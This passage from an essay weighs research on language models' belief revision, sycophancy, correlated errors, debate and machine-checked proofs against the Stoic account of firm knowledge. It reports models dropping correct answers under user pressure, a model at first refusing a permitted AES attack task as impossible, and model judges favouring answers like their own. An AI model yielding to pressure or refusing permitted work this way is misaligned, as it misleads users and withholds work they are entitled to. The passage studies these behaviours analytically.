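| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The two Llama models changed their answers more often under pressure than in response to evidence. The comparison is not quite fair, because the first column covers questions the model got right and the others cover questions it got wrong, which were probably harder. Still, a person who changed answers this way would be far from irrefutable.

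Training a model to resist pressure often made it resist evidence as well. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its right answers on a fact-checking test, the rate at which it yielded to pressure fell by 32.9 points, but the rate at which it corrected wrong answers after seeing a reference note fell by 53.7. Training it to accept evidence on arithmetic problems raised its correction rate by 15.0 points, but also raised its yielding rate by 11.7. Even when they trained the four models for both goals at once, resistance to pressure and correction failed to improve together in seven of sixteen cases.

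The same trade-off appears in more capable models. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four commercial models multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer, either from the user or from a source that the prompt described as reliable. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, and the other half were wrong answers to questions it had got right. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the user's suggestions and 98% of the reliable source's, while Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%.

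Opus 5 looks much firmer than Sonnet 5, but if it adopted only 27% of the reliable source's suggestions and half of those suggestions were right, it accepted at most about 54% of the right ones. On the same assumption, Sonnet 5 adopted at least about 96% of the wrong ones. Shapira and colleagues judge a change of mind by the evidence available at the time, so they would not blame a model for following a reliable source into error. A Stoic would be stricter, since a person who has really grasped something should not let an expert talk her out of it.

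Shapira and colleagues found little sign that this behaviour is flattery. When they told the models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer, the user's false belief still shifted the answers by about as much. In two small open models, they also set to zero 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported yielding to users. The models then yielded less, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. So at least in those models, the two behaviours depend on some of the same weights.

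When a user states a false belief, a model may abandon a right answer and become uncertain rather than adopt a wrong answer. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) counts these cases separately. In Stoic terms, the model has suspended judgement, which is a loss if it had a cognitive grasp of the answer but is better than a false opinion. All three models in the study shifted from right answers to uncertainty less often when they reasoned before answering.

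### Whether the reason does the persuading

Ma and colleagues' tests don't show why the models changed their answers. The pressure message contained a wrong answer and the reference notes supported the right one, so a model that adopted whatever answer it was shown would do badly on the pressure test but well on the notes test, where it would appear to respond to evidence without weighing any.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the effect of the user's attitude from the effect of the answer the user supplied. After a model answered a short factual question, the user might ask again, agree, say the answer was wrong, or state another answer with or without saying the first was wrong. Asking again or agreeing corrected almost no errors. Supplying the correct answer corrected at least four times as many in every full-size test, and supplying a plausible wrong answer turned many correct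 answers wrong. On two sets of questions, 70–91% of the corrected answers from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models repeated the user's words exactly.

Tran then took 81 errors that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked again. Further asking corrected two, and starting a new chat corrected none. Offering the option to abstain also corrected none. The model abstained on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of those it had been getting right, so its abstentions only partly separated errors from correct answers. Stating the correct answer corrected 75–95% of the errors, depending on the phrasing. A retrieved sentence corrected 67–76% if it contained the answer and at most 12% if it did not (16% when another model judged whether the answer was there).

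Nobody could work these facts out, so a sentence without the answer may have given the model nothing to reason from. A better test of reasoning would tell the model in the bridge example that work began in 1928 and took three years, and see whether it corrected its answer from 1934 to 1931.

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, varied the quality of the evidence they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Both models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Good evidence raised both confidence and accuracy. Conflicting evidence, in which misinformation replaced the original, had no consistent effect on stated confidence. On school mathematics problems, it reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy from 7.8% to 2.3% but raised its confidence from 74% to 93%. On science questions, it reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 67.5% and its confidence from 92.5% to 87.5%.

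They also gave the models explanations that reached the right answer by guesswork or a vague memory. These raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the science questions to 88%. A Stoic would have called these answers lucky, because the model took them from someone who was only guessing. Good and bad evidence together worked nearly as well as good evidence alone, which suggests that the models could ignore misinformation when they also had the correct account.

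Models give some weight to how reliable a speaker is. The four models that Shapira and colleagues tested followed a source more often as its stated record of accuracy improved. But models can also give an unreliable speaker too much weight, as Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it which one a fictitious adviser model had chosen and how accurate that adviser was. An adviser that is right 50% of the time on a question with two options is no better than a coin toss. Yet when this adviser disagreed and Gemma could not see its own earlier answer, Gemma usually switched to the other option unless its initial confidence had been above about 77%.

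Bayes' rule gives the right size for such a change. Suppose the bridge opened in either 1931 or 1934, the model is 80% confident of 1931, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says 1934. The model's confidence in 1931 should become

(0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.24/0.38 ≈ 0.63.

The bridge model should become less sure but keep its answer. In the experiment, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as the rule allows, on average. A change of that size would lower the bridge model's confidence from 0.80 to about 0.37, and it would switch its answer to 1934. Advice that agreed with Gemma moved its confidence only about 1.1 times as far as the rule allows.

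### Standing firm without a reason

In the same experiment, Gemma was also less likely to change its answer when it could see it. Opposing advice changed the answer 39.2% of the time when it was visible, compared with 85.0% when it was hidden. Seeing its own answer also raised Gemma's confidence by about 0.21, although an answer is not evidence for itself. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the visible answer with the wrong one on an easy question about which of two numbers was even, Gemma rejected it in 74.5% of cases, which suggests it was not merely copying.

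*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a similar bias in six open models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in the same answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence. A model can thus give too much weight to its own answer and also change it too easily when contradicted, and whether it keeps the answer 1931 may depend on which tendency is stronger in that conversation.

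A model may also keep its answer because it barely detects the objection. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, had users express doubts about climate change, vaccines and evolution to three small open models. On climate, none of them retreated from the scientific consensus after a single sceptical message. Llama 3.1 8B asserted the consensus about three times as often as before, while Mistral 7B hardly changed. A probe of the models' hidden activity could tell neutral from sceptical prompts perfectly in Llama and the third model, Qwen2.5 7B, but only 72% of the time in Mistral. Cheon calls firmness like Mistral's accidental.

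A model's firmness in one case was also a poor guide to its firmness in others. When the sceptical user persisted for five turns, Llama rebutted climate myths more strongly but stated the underlying facts more weakly. On vaccines, even one strongly sceptical message slightly weakened its rebuttals. Mistral became more assertive over the five turns, so it may have needed more pressure before it reacted.

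### Whether stability is a fair counterpart of firm assent

Unlike stated confidence, graded stability captures one part of firm assent, the way a belief's security depends on what else the believer accepts. But a false belief can be stable too. Suppose the model has confused the bridge with another of a similar name, and has also taken the engineer, the plaque and the start of construction from that other bridge. It dates the opening to 1934, and all its other beliefs about the bridge agree, so the false date would get a high stability score. Dies and colleagues point out that a wrong judgement that resisted all counterevidence would be very stable without being reliable. They treat stability as a description of a model's beliefs, not as a score to maximise.

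Tran found something similar inside Qwen2.5-7B. Tran trained a probe to recognise correct first answers, and later in the conversation it gave higher readings both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one. The probe seemed to track whether the answer persisted rather than whether it was true, though the result did not hold on new questions in four of the other models.

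Requiring the stable belief to be true would not be enough. Mistral was right about the climate and kept its position, but its reasons had little to do with its steadiness. Stability also covers only the claims that a model already accepts or leaves open, and an opponent can bring up a new one. Chrysippus's students faced questioners who led them from one harmless admission to the next, and someone whose belief withstands everything else she believes now may still give it up because of something she is led to admit.

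Ma and colleagues' pair of measures comes closer to what the Stoics wanted, because it penalises both weak assent and stubbornness. The Stoic sage would never give up a right answer under pressure, and she would have no wrong answers to correct. Models make mistakes, so they need both measures. If a model keeps its right answers and gives up its wrong ones when it sees good evidence, that is some sign that its right answers rest on reasons. Neither Opus 5 nor Sonnet 5 did both in Shapira and colleagues' tests.

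Even these measures do not test irrefutability. To test that, the user has to offer an argument and the model has to find the flaw in it. Tran cites an earlier study in which ChatGPT often could not defend a correct answer against invalid arguments. In the bridge example, a user might say that the plaque reads 1934, so the bridge must have opened then. A model with something like the Stoic virtue would check the archive and reply that the plaque marks the widening of the bridge, three years after it opened. That would be a good answer to one objection, but the Stoics required the sage to have an answer to every objection, and no finite number of tests could show that a model did.

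## Whether confirmation by others turns opinion into knowledge

According to a popular account of Stoicism, a person reaches certain knowledge only by checking her conviction against the expertise of her peers and the collective judgement of humankind. The account cites no ancient text for this. If the account is right, a language model's answer should come closer to firm knowledge when other models or people confirm it.

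### What the ancient definitions require

None of the main ancient definitions of knowledge mentions peers. In the passage of Sextus that Hensley quotes, firm knowledge is a cognitive grasp that argument cannot change. Stobaeus lists several definitions (2.73–74), including a system of such grasps and a settled state of mind that argument cannot shake. Diogenes Laertius (7.47) gives a similar pair of definitions. All of these concern the person's own impressions and assents, and how well they hold together, so a sage could satisfy them without confirmation from anyone else.

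A duty to consult others would also fit badly with the rest of the theory. Sages were so rare, if there were any, that a sage might have no peers to consult. She would then have to seek confirmation from people who are not wise, and Stobaeus reports that the Stoics called all such people insane because they are ignorant of themselves and their own concerns.

Other people mattered to a Stoic's training because it is hard to become irrefutable without opponents who raise objections. If a person can answer every objection, her grasp is firm whether or not her opponents come to agree with her.

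### Preconceptions and common notions

The Stoic account of concepts that everyone shares comes closest to the popular claim that confirmation by others turns opinion into knowledge. Hensley explains that Chrysippus counted *preconceptions*, general concepts that people form naturally from repeated perceptions, among the cognitive impressions. People everywhere form such concepts in much the same way, so ancient writers also call them *common notions*. Plutarch wrote a treatise accusing the Stoics of contradicting these notions.

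These notions are very general. Epictetus says in the *Discourses* (1.22) that Jews, Syrians, Egyptians and Romans all agree that holiness comes before everything else, but disagree about whether eating pork is holy. The disputes begin when people apply a shared concept to a particular case. Everyone might know from common notions what a bridge is, but nobody can work out from them when a particular bridge was built.

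Seneca goes further in Letter 117, where he argues against his own school's doctrine that wisdom is a good but being wise is not. He says that Stoics give great weight to what all people presume and treat their agreement as evidence of truth. His example is the existence of gods, since he thinks no people is so lawless as to believe in none. He then points out that everybody considers both wisdom and being wise to be goods. Seneca therefore uses general agreement as evidence, but he does not make it a condition for knowledge.

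In *On the Happy Life* he seems to take the opposite view. He calls the crowd's approval a sign of the worst choice and says that people who go where everyone else is going are like sheep. The two passages are consistent if agreement is evidence only when people have reached it separately, as they do when each forms the concept of a tree from trees she has seen, and not when they have copied one another.

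In Cicero's *On the Nature of the Gods*, the sceptic Cotta asks how the Stoics can let the opinion of fools settle so important a question when they say that all fools are mad. A Stoic could answer that even fools have cognitive impressions, and that nature gives people their preconceptions before folly has distorted them much. This answer is less convincing for gods than for trees, because most people first learn about gods from their parents and not by perceiving them.

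### The case for checking with others

Whatever the Stoics thought, there is good reason to check with others, because people often cannot detect their own mistakes. The man who took Publius Servilius for his twin Quintus noticed nothing wrong, but the twins' mother could have corrected him. Hila argues that justification is spread across a community, because no individual can hold all the reasons for what she believes. A historian who dates a bridge may rely on an archivist to authenticate the record and an engineer to interpret the ironwork, and each of the three understands a part of the case that the others take on trust.

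Checking works best when the checkers' mistakes are independent. If three people make independent mistakes on yes-or-no questions and each is right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as such a group grows. But if the three share every error, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as one person alone.

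Most real groups fall in between. For example, if one question in ten misleads everybody, each checker might be right only 20% of the time on those questions and 86.7% of the time on the rest, which is still 80% overall.

| Number of checkers | Majority right if errors are independent | Majority right if one question in ten misleads everybody | Majority right if checkers share every error |
|---|---|---|---|
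| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.7% | 80% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% | 80% |
| Very many | Approaches 100% | Approaches 90% | 80% |

In the middle case, no group can do better than about 90%, because adding people only makes the majority more reliably wrong on the misleading questions. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as a group grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of situations in which each member is more likely to be wrong than right.

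The Stoics would not have counted agreement among checkers as knowledge, even if the checkers were completely independent. When three independent checkers who are each right 80% of the time all agree, they are right 98.5% of the time (0.512 out of 0.520). Someone who accepts their verdict only because of the vote could still be wrong, and so has an opinion, though a well-supported one.

### How often models make the same mistakes

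A user who doubts one chatbot's answer can easily ask two others. If all three date a bridge to 1931, their agreement is stronger evidence the less often models make the same mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both miss a multiple-choice question. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each, this happened 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, which suggests models may become less useful as checks on each other as they improve.

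Random choice is a low bar for comparison, since question writers try to make some wrong options tempting. But if most models choose the same wrong option, a majority vote will be wrong whatever made that option tempting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the votes didn't show which one.

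A common way to express this is to ask how many independent voters a panel is worth. If *n* voters' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the answer is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent voters. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions but were right on only 90.9% of those.

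Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer, so some of the shared "errors" may be cases where models read a sentence the same way as each other but differently from most people. The corresponding figure for human annotators on the same questions was 5.8, so people's mistakes overlapped too, though much less.

Asking different models is at least better than asking one model repeatedly. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates. Their errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from two different models. Even with a correlation of 0.59, 30 answers from different models are equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones.

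The obvious remedy is to combine models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this helps less than one would hope. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

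Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Using more accurate models can therefore help more than using more varied ones.

Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open models, using two methods to read each model's verdicts from its hidden activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share was slightly higher for mixed pairs. When they used the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

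They also found a way to catch some shared errors without an answer key, by giving the models pairs of claims such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models each accept both claims, both have made a mistake. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, nothing distinguishes this from agreement on the truth. The sceptics' fourth premise therefore applies to a pair of models too.

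In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems and found that every model failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. No method that picks one of the models' answers, including voting, could therefore have been right more than 94.8% of the time. The average correlation between pairs of models does not determine this limit, because sets of models with the same average can differ in how often they all fail together. The 5.2% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 17 such problems.

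Shared errors also distort calibration measurements when a model marks the answers, because it tends to accept wrong answers it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. A model that often gets the dates of bridges wrong could appear well calibrated if the judge had learned from the same inaccurate websites.

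If the three chatbots give the user different years, at least one must be wrong, so disagreement is more informative than agreement. If they agree, she should ask where each got the date, because three models that rely on one website provide only one source of evidence. A page from the county archive and a newspaper report from the day of the opening are closer to two independent sources.

### Debate and model judges

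Models can also read each other's answers and reply, which should improve their accuracy if exchanging reasons helps. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debates among five copies of a model with a simple majority vote on their first answers. For Qwen2.5 7B, average accuracy over seven tests was 72.1% for a single copy, 73.8% for the best form of debate and 76.9% for the vote. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Both are small, older models, but most of the improvement for a larger one, Qwen2.5 32B, also came from the vote.

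Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each debater's belief is like an urn of balls. Suppose an urn holds three balls for the right answer and one for the wrong answer. The debater draws its answer from the urn, so it is right 75% of the time. It then sees the answer of another debater in the same state and adds a matching ball. The expected share of balls for the right answer is now

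0.75 × 4/5 + 0.25 × 3/5 = 0.75,

exactly what it was before. Each debater may become more or less confident, but on average the debate moves nobody towards the truth.

These imaginary debaters count answers and ignore reasons. A Stoic would probably not call that a debate, but the experiments suggest that the actual models' reasons added little either. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that if each answer comes with a confidence that tends to be higher when the answer is right, debaters who give more weight to confident answers do move towards the truth on average. Debate of this kind can therefore make good use of confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones, but it does not compensate when confidence fails to do so.

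In another kind of debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific developments. In the main experiment, each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading the debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is encouraging but not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Hearing from a single adviser, who might be arguing for either side, made no significant difference.

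Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding more model judges did not significantly improve results. When copies of one model deliberated as a panel, minority judges that were right switched to the wrong view more often than minority judges that were wrong switched to the right one, even when the judges that were right had been more confident. On panels of different models, the pattern was reversed.

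A weaker judge may gain more from hearing both sides. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate beat a single adviser on programming problems, but its advantage shrank by about three quarters when the judge was a model with 122 billion parameters instead of 35 billion. The gap narrowed because the stronger judge was better at assessing a single adviser, not because debate had become worse.

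### Expert agreement about HAWK

Human experts are presumably more independent of each other than models are, but they can share a mistake for years. HAWK is a *digital signature scheme*, a method for proving who sent a message, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate for a United States standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, then found a much faster attack in about 60 hours.

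HAWK relies on a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but had not shown whether HAWK's lattice had a symmetry that could be found efficiently. Mythos found one, which reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, so the discovery did not break HAWK completely. Doubling the size of the keys would restore the original security but remove most of HAWK's advantage over its rivals. PostQuantum.com reported that the designers withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the attack.

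The reviewers' agreement was weaker evidence that HAWK was secure than "two years of expert review" suggests. Each reviewer had failed to find a good attack, which is not a proof of security, and people with similar training are likely to try similar things and fail in similar ways. A cryptographer's blog post, Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), points out that the attack used the field's existing tools more thoroughly and needed no new mathematics. A careful reviewer could still have grasped that nobody had published a faster attack, and would have gone wrong, like Sphaerus with his wax pomegranates, only by assenting to more than that.

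Models can be poor checks on each other, but even copies of one model can correct each other when they have done different work on a problem. During the discovery, two copies of Mythos investigated the key idea. The first rejected it as infeasible, but the second found a way to make it work, and after exchanging messages both agreed that the attack was effective.

Models can also inherit the consensus they are supposed to test. When Anthropic asked Claude to improve the best attacks on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, Claude at first refused to try, saying the task was impossible because so many people had already studied AES. After some encouragement, it found an attack on a weakened version of AES that ran 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks.

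Researchers confirmed the two results very differently. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weakened test version, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. One success of this kind outweighs two years in which nobody found anything. The AES attack would take far too much computation to run, even on the weakened cipher, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

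### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Computer scientists agreed about the Exponential Time Hypothesis for much longer. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether *n* variables can each be set to "true" or "false" so that every condition on a list is satisfied. Each condition has three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods were known, but according to the hypothesis, the time any method needs in the worst cases must grow exponentially with *n*.

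On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had refuted the 27-year-old hypothesis. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that many claims about which problems are too hard to solve quickly had depended on it. Most of these claims took the form "if the hypothesis is true, this problem is hard". Researchers who asserted only the conditional are still right, although it no longer shows that the problem is hard. Those who believed the hypothesis itself held an opinion, no matter how many colleagues shared it.

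If nearly everyone believes a conjecture, few people spend years looking for a counterexample, and the lack of counterexamples can then seem to confirm it. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood says that people's belief in another conjecture, which an OpenAI model had settled, had probably limited their progress. Experts' failures to refute such a conjecture are not independent of their agreement, which is part of the reason they did not try harder.

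### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Both refutations came with proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A small program called the *kernel* accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results in the file. Anyone with the file can rerun the check, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote the proof.

Khaitan and colleagues, who tested a model's forecasts on 100 conjectures, report in an appendix that their Lean certificates consist of 13 files with about 13,000 lines. None of the files leaves a gap to fill later, and the main theorems rest only on three standard axioms. Unless Lean's kernel has a fault, no argument can overturn the derivations. That security is part of what the Stoics wanted from firm knowledge, but a reader who relies on a certificate may have grasped only that the kernel accepted the file,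 and may be unable to answer an objection herself.

A certificate guarantees the theorem only as written in the file, with whatever assumptions it makes. Lean's main mathematical library does not yet cover some of the geometry the conjectures needed, so Khaitan and colleagues wrote the missing facts into several theorems as assumptions. The certificates for those theorems show that the conclusions follow if those facts hold. Similarly, Lean could certify that a bridge was finished in 1931 if work began in 1928 and took exactly three years, but it could not check the start date or the duration against the county archive.

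The theorem may also fail to match the question people wanted to answer. One conjecture in the study was that every function satisfying a certain equation, along with some other conditions, must be quadratic. The researchers' version allowed a number *a* in the equation to be 0, in which case the equation holds automatically. The model refuted this version with the function ½(*x*² + *y*²) + *x*⁴, and Lean accepted the proof. The proof is correct, but it leaves the intended question open. Another question omitted a technical condition from the original, and the model's counterexample depended on the omission. Khaitan and colleagues counted neither result as a success.

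To catch mismatches, the researchers used one model to translate each Lean statement back into literal English, without repairing any errors, and another to compare the translation with the source. This caught mistakes in earlier drafts, including an omission that would have left one of a theorem's assumptions without content. All 13 final versions passed, even the two that answered the wrong question, because those two Lean statements matched the questions as the researchers had written them. To notice that a written question is wrong, someone has to know what the mathematicians who posed it meant. The translator and the judge were also both models, so they might misread a statement in the same way.

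Anthropic relied on a similar review for its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to the company's paper, quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), AI models wrote the Lean proof, other instances of the same models reviewed it, and models also compared it with the printed version. A review by copies of the same model provides little independent confirmation. But the theorem does not depend on that review, since the kernel checked every step. Even if the Lean proof differed from the printed one, the result would stand as long as the Lean file stated the right theorem.

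According to the blog Cryptography Engineering, it often takes human experts to decide whether a file states the right theorem. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, they have to confirm that the file defines 3-SAT, an algorithm and its running time in the usual way. This is much less work than following the whole proof, and several people can do it without first hearing what the others think.
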